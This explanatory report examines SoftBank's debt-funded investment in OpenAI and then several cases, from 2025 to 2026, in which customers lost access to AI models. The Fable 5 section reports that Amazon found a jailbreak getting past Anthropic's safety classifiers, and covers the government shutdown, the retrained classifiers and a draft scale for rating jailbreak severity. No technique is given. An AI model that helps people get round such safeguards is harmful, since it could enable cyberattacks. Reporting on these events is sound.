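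SoftBank has not changed its valuation of OpenAI since March, and the lack of new gains has hurt its profits. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reports that OpenAI brought in 2.16 trillion yen of investment gains in the six months to September 2025, more than half of SoftBank's total. In the same period of 2026, OpenAI brought in none. SoftBank's investment gains fell by 56%, and it went from a record half-year profit to a loss of 768 billion yen, or about $4.9 billion.

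### How SoftBank paid for the shares in 2025

At first SoftBank raised much of the money by selling shares in other companies. Between June and December 2025 it sold $12.7 billion of its T-Mobile shares, and in October it sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion.

SoftBank also took out larger margin loans, which are secured on shares. If the shares fall far enough, the borrower has to add cash or more shares, or the lender can sell the ones it holds. SoftBank raised its loan against Arm, the chip designer it controls, from $13.5 billion to $20 billion. It raised another, against shares in its Japanese phone business, SoftBank Corp., to 1.2 trillion yen, or nearly $8 billion. The whole group added $27 billion of debt in the last three months of 2025, according to Narioka and Brown's *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet*. Its Arm shares were then worth about $115 billion, so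 the Arm loan was small compared with the shares behind it.

SoftBank became more dependent on OpenAI both by selling other assets and by borrowing to invest in it. By February 2026, OpenAI made up about 27% of SoftBank's net asset value (its holdings minus its debt), according to IFR, a capital markets publication. Suppose an investor has $27 in OpenAI, $73 in other companies and no debt. If it sells $10 of the other shares to buy more of OpenAI, OpenAI rises to 37% of its holdings. If it borrows the $10 instead, OpenAI rises only to 34%, because the investor keeps its other shares, but it now has a debt to repay. IFR noted that SoftBank still had about $30 billion of listed shares it could sell, and that selling them would leave it even more exposed to OpenAI.

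### The $40 billion bridge loan

SoftBank needed the next $30 billion faster than it could sell assets, so it arranged a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term money. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) names JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Japan's three largest banks as the lenders. They agreed to lend up to $40 billion without collateral until 25 March 2027.

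SoftBank drew $30 billion of the loan. The last $10 billion came on 1 July 2026 and paid for that day's purchase of OpenAI shares, as SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms. By then SoftBank had less than nine months to find other money to repay the loan, and it could not count on raising that money by selling OpenAI shares.

It managed this with six months to spare. SoftBank repaid the last $25.9 billion on 15 September and later cancelled the part it had never used. These were its main sources of new money between April and September 2026:

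| Source | Amount | Main use, where SoftBank gave one |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year loan from about 20 banks | $11.87 billion | Repaying the bridge loan |
| Forward sale of all its Intel shares | $7.35 billion | Repaying the bridge loan |
| Increase in the loan against Arm shares | $5.0 billion | Repaying the bridge loan |
| Loan using OpenAI shares | $10 billion | None given |
| Bonds in yen and foreign currencies | 4.07 trillion yen (about $26 billion) | September's foreign-currency bonds paid for the last OpenAI purchase |

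SoftBank first sought $10 billion from the two-year loan, and banks lent it $11.87 billion, people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg (*Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, Business Standard, 2026). The dollar bonds SoftBank offered were high-yield, or "junk", bonds.

SoftBank no longer has to repay a large bridge loan in March 2027, but that loan was unsecured, and part of the money that replaced it ties up shares in Arm and Intel. In the Intel deal, SoftBank took cash up front for shares it would hand over later. Intel's share price then rose, and SoftBank recorded a loss of 322 billion yen, about $2 billion, on the contract. It still made far more than that on Intel over the same six months, but it had given up some of the later gains to pay for OpenAI.

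Interest has also become a large cost. SoftBank's finance costs were 791 billion yen in the six months to September 2026, against 772 billion in the whole previous financial year, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026). Some of the increase was a one-off charge for repaying the bridge loan early. The rest will continue, and SoftBank's OpenAI shares bring in no income to pay it while OpenAI is losing money.

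### The loan that depends on OpenAI's value

In August 2026 the Vision Fund borrowed $10 billion in what SoftBank calls a "loan using OpenAI shares". Singh reports that the collateral is the borrower's cash account and that SoftBank has not formally pledged the shares, which several news reports describe less precisely as collateral. But if the shares lose significant value, the borrower may have to add cash to the account or repay the loan early.

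With an ordinary margin loan, such as one against Arm shares, the bank can sell the shares on the stock market if the borrower gets into trouble. If the bank took OpenAI shares instead, it would have to find a private buyer, probably just as other investors were losing confidence in the company, so a right to more cash from the borrower is worth more to it than a right to the shares.

Because of the cash requirement, a fall in OpenAI's value could cost SoftBank money immediately, even if it had no plans to sell. Suppose SoftBank has borrowed $10 billion, the lenders want the loan to stay at or below a third of the value of the OpenAI shares named in the contract, and those shares are worth $40 billion. A 60% fall would leave the shares worth $16 billion, which would support a loan of only $5.3 billion. SoftBank would have to provide the other $4.7 billion in cash. The actual limits may be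 quite different.

The fall could also come all at once, because an unlisted company's share price may stay the same for months and then drop sharply when the company next raises money. Arm's share price changes every day, so those who lend against Arm shares can ask for a little more cash each time it drops.

Lenders hesitated for much of the year before agreeing to the loan. 赵 reported in May that SoftBank had cut its target to $6 billion because it could not find banks to lend $10 billion. The loan was still held up in early August because lenders had become more cautious about credit backed by private companies, according to a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (2026). Makiko Yoshimura of S&P said of SoftBank's two main holdings that "Arm has a solid credit profile but OpenAI is very weak". SoftBank had borrowed against shares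 in Alibaba and Yahoo before, but Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) points out that those businesses were profitable.

SoftBank eventually got the full $10 billion, and the cash requirement probably helped. Semafor also found that many of the banks in the deal had already lent SoftBank money to buy the OpenAI shares. If OpenAI's value fell, these banks could lose money on both loans, so the number of loans is a poor measure of how widely the risk is spread. SoftBank reduced this overlap when it repaid the bridge loan in September.

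A stock market listing would make SoftBank's OpenAI shares easier to sell or borrow against, and they would automatically convert into ordinary shares. But in September Altman said OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it was dealing with safety-related concerns. That weekend, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for the industry to develop more capable models more slowly. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the next trading day. SoftBank's lenders and shareholders therefore have a financial interest in how soon OpenAI lists and how fast it develops its models.

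### OpenAI as a tenant

SoftBank also expects to earn rent from OpenAI, which has signed long leases for SoftBank-backed data centres in Texas and Ohio. The largest is the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed power and data-centre developer, is expected to build, own and run 8 gigawatts of capacity there and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. That is nearly twice the 4.5 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreement with Oracle.

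These leases could steady SoftBank's income in a mild downturn. A tenant can keep paying rent after its share price halves, and a long lease makes it easier for the owner to borrow for construction. But the leases would do little to protect SoftBank if OpenAI ran short of cash. SoftBank would then have a less valuable stake in OpenAI and a tenant that might not pay, while the property developer still had construction loans to repay. Oracle would also risk missed payments from OpenAI, but it owns no large stake in the company.

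A SoftBank subsidiary had paid $9.5 billion by September 2026 to reserve and buy power equipment for data centres in the United States. Its projects then changed, and SoftBank recorded a loss of $3.7 billion, mostly deposits it could not get back. SoftBank said none of this loss related to PORTS-Pike. It also got a conditional right to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on equipment it buys over the next ten years.

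SoftBank lost $7.0 billion in one quarter, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Yoshimitsu Goto, its finance chief, said the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). OpenAI had not missed a payment or lost value in SoftBank's accounts. The loss came partly from committing money early to an uncertain building plan. A shareholder with no construction business would not have faced that risk.

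### How one fall could spread

Investors and lenders judge SoftBank's debt mainly by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is its debt divided by the value of its assets. To see how a fall in one holding changes the ratio, suppose SoftBank's assets are worth 100, with 30 in OpenAI, 30 in Arm and 40 in everything else, and its debt is 20. This split is close to S&P's estimate that OpenAI would make up about 30% of the portfolio after the latest investment, roughly level with Arm.

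| | At the start | OpenAI falls by 60% | Arm also falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Arm | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Other assets | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total assets | 100 | 82 | 67 |
| Debt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Net asset value | 80 | 62 | 47 |
| LTV | 20% | 24% | 30% |

Even a severe fall in OpenAI's value raises the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) by only about four percentage points, because other assets make up most of the portfolio. The ratio becomes a problem when Arm's value falls too, which is quite plausible because both companies' values depend on spending on AI. If the other assets lost a fifth of their value on top of OpenAI's fall, the LTV would reach 34%.

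SoftBank's policy is to keep its own LTV below 25% in normal times and below 35% in an emergency. To lower its LTV from 30% to 25% in the example, it would have to sell assets worth about 4.3 and use the money to pay off debt. Selling that much, about a tenth of the "other" holdings, would be manageable. But it would be selling after prices had fallen, and it would probably keep the OpenAI shares because they are the hardest to sell.

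After the October payment, SoftBank's OpenAI stake was worth about $110 billion at SoftBank's own valuation. A 60% fall would reduce that by about $66 billion, before deducting Son's share. The write-down would be more than twice SoftBank's record annual profit of $31.3 billion, made in the year to March 2026.

The write-down would use no cash. SoftBank would have to pay out cash if lenders asked for more under the $10 billion loan. It would also find it harder to borrow because its assets would be worth less. The rent would be at risk later, and only if OpenAI could no longer raise enough money to cover its losses, which a sharp drop in its valuation would make more likely.

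### Why SoftBank and S&P report different ratios

SoftBank reported a loan-to-value ratio (LTV) of 17.0% at the end of March 2026, while S&P put it at 33% for the same date. Most of the difference comes from how they treat loans secured on shares. S&P counts these loans as debt, but SoftBank subtracts them from both its debt and the value of its holdings, under the definition in its annual report (SoftBank Group, 2026).

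Suppose SoftBank's holdings are worth 100 and it has debts of 33, of which 19 is secured on shares. S&P's method divides 33 by 100 and gets 33%. SoftBank's method takes 19 from both numbers, divides 14 by 81, and gets 17%. These amounts are illustrative, but they show how two careful calculations can come out so far apart. The gap also matters in a downturn:

| Method | At the start | After OpenAI falls by 60% and Arm by 50% |
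|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's: secured loans left out | 14 ÷ 81 = 17% | 14 ÷ 48 = 29% |
| S&P's: secured loans included | 33 ÷ 100 = 33% | 33 ÷ 67 = 49% |

SoftBank's method makes sense if a lender can claim only the shares behind its loan, because SoftBank could then give up those shares and owe nothing more. But SoftBank would more likely find cash to keep its Arm shares than let banks take them, because Arm is one of its two largest holdings. S&P's figure is therefore the better guide to how much pressure SoftBank would be under when prices fall.

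In March 2026 S&P lowered its outlook for SoftBank from stable to negative, which means a cut in the credit rating had become more likely. S&P was worried that investing another $30 billion in OpenAI would leave SoftBank with weaker assets that were harder to sell, according to Longport's *S&P downgrades SoftBank's rating to negative*. Despite the article's headline, S&P kept the rating itself at BB+, the highest junk grade and one step below Oracle's. It said SoftBank could improve its standing by listing some of its companies and reducing its loan-to-value ratio, as S&P calculates it, to below 35%.

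In its latest action, on 16 July 2026, S&P returned SoftBank's outlook to stable and again kept its rating at BB+, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). S&P changed the outlook mainly because Arm's share price had risen; SoftBank was no less dependent on OpenAI than before. S&P expected its measure of SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio to have fallen to between 20% and 25% in June.

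Some of that improvement has since disappeared. SoftBank's own LTV fell to 13.0% in June but rose to 15.9% by the end of September, while its net asset value dropped from 72.3 trillion yen to 59.8 trillion. The September ratio leaves out the final $10 billion that SoftBank paid OpenAI the next day. Adding that amount to both its debt and its holdings would raise the LTV to nearly 18%.

Rating agencies and SoftBank disagree about more than calculations. After the February deal, the Japanese agency JCR said it would watch OpenAI's business closely (*SoftBank Group Announces Follow-on Investment in OpenAI*, 2026). Moody's still rates SoftBank even though the company withdrew its request for ratings in 2020. In August 2026, SoftBank called Moody's views groundless and said it might take legal action (*Comment on Moody’s Release Related to Unsolicited Ratings*, 2026). Moody's has less information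 than the agencies whose analysts meet SoftBank's managers, but investors may still find it useful to hear from an agency that SoftBank did not choose.

### Can SoftBank afford the debt?

Son believes that AI will be far larger than earlier waves of technology and that OpenAI is its clear leader. He has said the change will be 50 times as large as the internet boom and called talk of an AI bubble "blasphemy". He thinks any fall in AI shares would be a good time to buy. SoftBank's experience with Alibaba somewhat supports this view, since Son kept that investment through a crash and made a fortune. But an investor needs cash to buy when prices fall, and SoftBank would need cash to pay its debts at the same time.

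Richard Kaye, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Comgest, calls the debt sustainable because SoftBank borrows less than 25% of the value of shares it could readily sell, and because banks are still willing to lend against its holdings. He argues that if OpenAI disappointed investors, SoftBank would take a one-off write-down but would own enough other shares to avoid running out of cash.

Critics are more worried about the combination of SoftBank's debt and its stake in OpenAI. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, describes buying SoftBank's shares as partly a bet on OpenAI with borrowed money, which increases both gains and losses. Richard Windsor of the research firm Radio Free Mobile thinks SoftBank could well face a cash crisis if OpenAI falls short. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors points out that Arm's value can fall while the loan against it stays the same size. He thinks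 OpenAI may be worth no more than $300 billion. At that price, SoftBank's 13% would be worth about $39 billion, compared with the $64.6 billion it paid. SoftBank needs OpenAI to be worth roughly $500 billion to recover its money, before interest.

Kaye is probably right that SoftBank would stay solvent. Even after the severe falls in the example, and with secured loans included, its assets would be worth about twice its debts. It also had 5.0 trillion yen (about $32 billion) of cash and other liquid funds in September 2026, although the final payment to OpenAI used about $10 billion of that the following day. SoftBank also refinanced the bridge loan early, when many investors doubted it could.

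His argument is weaker on whether SoftBank could get cash quickly. It relies on shares that SoftBank can sell immediately, but the company has sold its Nvidia shares, committed all its Intel shares and borrowed against part of its Arm stake. Its remaining holdings are harder to turn into cash than the total suggests. Banks' willingness to lend is also limited reassurance, because they could stop lending in a downturn, when SoftBank would need the money, as lenders to phone companies did in 2001.

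Investors have become more worried about SoftBank since the summer. Its shares had risen by about 70% in 2026 by early June, briefly making it Japan's most valuable company, but lost almost half their value by August. The price of credit default swaps, which insure SoftBank's debt against default, has also risen. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group CDS Rises to Near Year-High on S&P Outlook Cut* (2026) put it at about 355 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in March. BriefTea's *SoftBank credit risk hits highest since 2009 on OpenAI worries* reports that it passed 500 on 25 November, for the first time since 2009, and was about 585 by early December. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt costs $585,000 a year.

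A price of 585 basis points implies a chance of default of nearly 10% a year, under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking on risk, and some buyers may be using it to bet against OpenAI, whose shares they cannot trade on an exchange. The rise still casts doubt on the view that SoftBank's low LTV makes its debt safe. BriefTea links the rise to slower revenue growth at OpenAI, which SoftBank can do little about.

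SoftBank's refinancing has given it more time, as the $11.87 billion bank loan is not due until September 2028. If OpenAI lists successfully before then, SoftBank could sell some of its OpenAI shares to repay the loan. But if OpenAI first has to raise money at a much lower price, SoftBank may need to find cash for its lenders well before any listing.

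## Customers who lost access to their AI models, 2025 to 2026

Customers of an AI lab may have only days or hours to replace a model, whereas SoftBank had months to replace its bridge loan. Between June 2025 and June 2026, some customers lost access to models because a lab did not want to supply a competitor or had updated its products, and others because the US government intervened.

### Windsurf and Claude

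Windsurf makes a code editor in which AI models write and correct software, and many of its users preferred Anthropic's Claude. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said a few days later that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said the company was short of compute and wanted to reserve it for customers it expected to work with long term. Both reasons are plausible, and neither concerned how Windsurf used Claude or whether it paid its bills.

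Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough to replace what it had lost. It stopped offering Claude to free users unless they used their own Anthropic account, and it cut the price of using Google's Gemini. The editor kept working, but with less access to Claude, which many customers wanted. In July OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through, Google hired Mohan and several colleagues, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business. Anthropic restored direct access within days.

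A lab can therefore cut off a customer because of who might buy that customer. Only a contract that guarantees capacity for a fixed period, or requires long notice before the lab ends access, would protect the customer.

### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the app. Companies could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but most app users had no warning and no way to switch back. Some had instructions and routines that worked less well with GPT-5. Others missed the older model's warmer manner, and a few compared losing it to losing a friend.

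Sam Altman said the next day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. They had it within a week, but free users did not. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired the model for good. OpenAI retired it in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which could be hundreds of thousands of people.

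Labs retire models partly because every model they keep running uses chips that could serve a newer one. The protests in August worked because OpenAI still had GPT-4o and could switch it back on. Customers have much less influence when a government has ordered the change.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of War wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The two could not agree, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In early March the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government had never before applied that label to an American business (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed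 AI*).

Defence contractors had no part in the dispute, but they also lost access to Claude for Pentagon contracts. They could still use it for other customers. A company with both military and civilian work therefore had to keep Claude out of its Pentagon projects, or stop using it altogether to avoid using it on them by accident.

The White House argued that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces operate. Anthropic said in its legal complaint that it had set the limits because it understood Claude's risks and weaknesses better than anyone else. The department had a reasonable interest in not depending on a supplier that might refuse a lawful request, but it could have protected that interest by buying from another lab, without stopping its contractors from using Claude. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the designation legally dubious.

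Anthropic sued the department and more than a dozen other federal agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Its cases in California and Washington were still under way in late June. Within the government, the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

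### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to everyone. It first gave the model to 12 companies through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. By June about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

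Officials became uneasy as the list grew. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved another 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then told it about roughly 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

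On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. It said at the launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

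Amazon's researchers found one almost immediately. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the lab 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued against this, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. its customers had lost access to both models.

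Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick did not order a complete shutdown, and American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models.

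But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that switching the models off for everyone may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order's downsides obvious to Americans, but a company facing criminal penalties had good reason not to guess which users were foreign.

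### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks believed the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

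*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws Fable had found were minor, already known, and within the reach of other public models. The company also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another source close to Anthropic said only that officials had known about the launch and had not objected.

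The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Its source said the government made its first demand at 1 p.m. on Friday, while an official said talks had begun early that day. Even by Anthropic's account, the 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and Lutnick's letter came almost three hours later. The company therefore had more than 90 minutes, but still only an afternoon, to settle a dispute about a product already on sale to the public.

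Anthropic later published tests supporting its view of the jailbreak in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In these tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws as Fable. Fable had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order did not deny attackers any dangerous ability shown in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was disproportionate.

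The government has a stronger argument about what the jailbreak might have led to. Anthropic had said that the model underneath Fable was too dangerous for general release, so the product's safety depended on its safeguards. An official told Axios that other models were less worrying because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a small gap in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's, even if nobody has yet used it to do anything new. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

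Some critics saw the order as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from his department. Sacks denied any connection. Officials also put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which said on 26 June that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, at the administration's request. Hostility may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but their worries about the newest models extended beyond one company.

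Even if Anthropic had done what officials asked, customers would have lost Fable 5 on 12 June unless the lab could have repaired the safeguards within 90 minutes. The order mattered most afterwards, because Anthropic could no longer decide when to restore the models.

### Amazon's part

Anthropic's account of 30 June confirms earlier press reports that the order followed research by Amazon, which is Anthropic's investor, supplier and distributor. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. Their sources say that Jassy then mentioned it on a call he had arranged with White House officials about another matter, and that the officials urged him to tell Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's most advanced models. A source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion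 of Fable. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Amazon seems unlikely to have profited from the shutdown. It could no longer sell Fable 5, and the order threatened the value of its stake in Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon has competing models, but nobody has produced evidence that it reported the jailbreak to help them. It also had another reason to report it. Many government agencies and companies use Amazon's cloud, and Amazon could have been blamed if it had kept quiet and attackers had then used the jailbreak.

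It is also unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. After raising the problem, Amazon stayed out of the talks between Anthropic and the government, though it later helped Anthropic review the findings. At least in this case, a large shareholder reported a safety problem despite its interest in sales.

Customers who bought Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost Fable 5 as well.

### How the models came back

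Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It was unclear what Anthropic had to do. Sacks wanted it to fix the jailbreak, but an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

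Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials later that month, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

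| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 and other Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners | Available |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Available |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Available |
| From 1 July | The public, with more requests blocked | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow | Available |

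Mythos 5 returned first even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew who would use Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable, so Fable's return depended much more on whether its safeguards worked.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also said that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The product customers got back was slightly less useful than the one they had lost, because the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often and some routine coding and debugging went to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

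Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing capacity for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes or promises had persuaded officials. In his 26 June letter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick had kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

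Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Its draft scores each one on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools do not
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are accurate, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first point. If both sides had agreed on a scale, they might have had something more useful to argue about on 12 June than whether the problem was "narrow" or grave. But a scale would not have settled whether officials could trust a lab to score its own product.

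### What customers lost

Few customers have said publicly how much the shutdown harmed them. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most businesses had not had time to build much around it. A company whose product ran on Opus 4.8 would have noticed no change. The damage would probably have been far greater if the order had covered a model that customers had been using for a year.

Security teams with access to Mythos 5 and companies that had quickly moved to Fable 5 probably lost the most. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the models when it lost access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, but three days of use is weak evidence that losing it seriously harmed them.

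Subscribers also lost some of the use included in their plans. Anthropic had intended to offer Fable 5 at no extra cost for about two weeks, but subscribers had it for three days in June and another week in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, labs often subsidise their most powerful models at first, so the shutdown may have saved Anthropic some money in the short term.

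Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, gave the most detailed public account of harm. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so Lutnick's order would have barred them from Fable 5 even if Anthropic had kept it available to Americans. Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform". It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because AI was advancing too fast for the company ever to catch up.

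Legion's claim seems exaggerated. It had used Fable 5 for three days at most, and it could still use Anthropic's other models. Competitors that relied on Claude had lost Fable 5 too. But Legion could not know in June whether the shutdown would last two weeks or two years, and waiting while competitors built on other labs' models would have been risky.

Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question or on Legion's losses.

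The order also gave businesses a new reason to keep a second source of AI, even if they had not lost access. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off", and several European politicians called for AI that the United States could not withdraw.

### Was it legal?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department can impose that requirement by writing to a single company, without first consulting the public.

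The main legal doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. A customer in Canada sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Its rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the programmer's original instructions from it.

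The department could answer that a model's replies reveal more than an ordinary program's output, because a competitor can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the department has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

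Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The order was also much broader than the danger it was meant to prevent. Lutnick cited the risk from military intelligence services in a few countries, but he barred every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked why the department needed to do this, whether it had consulted other agencies and the public as the 2018 law requires, whether it had tested other labs' models in the same way, and who decided when access could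 return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The critics have the better argument about remote access under the rules as they stood in June, and the order might not have survived in court. But a lawsuit could take months and Anthropic had to comply within hours, so a legal challenge would have been little help to customers at the time. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, perhaps because a deal was likely to bring the models back sooner.

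Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that independent tests found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In June, Anthropic objected to the evidence and the lack of a fair process, not to the government having such a power.

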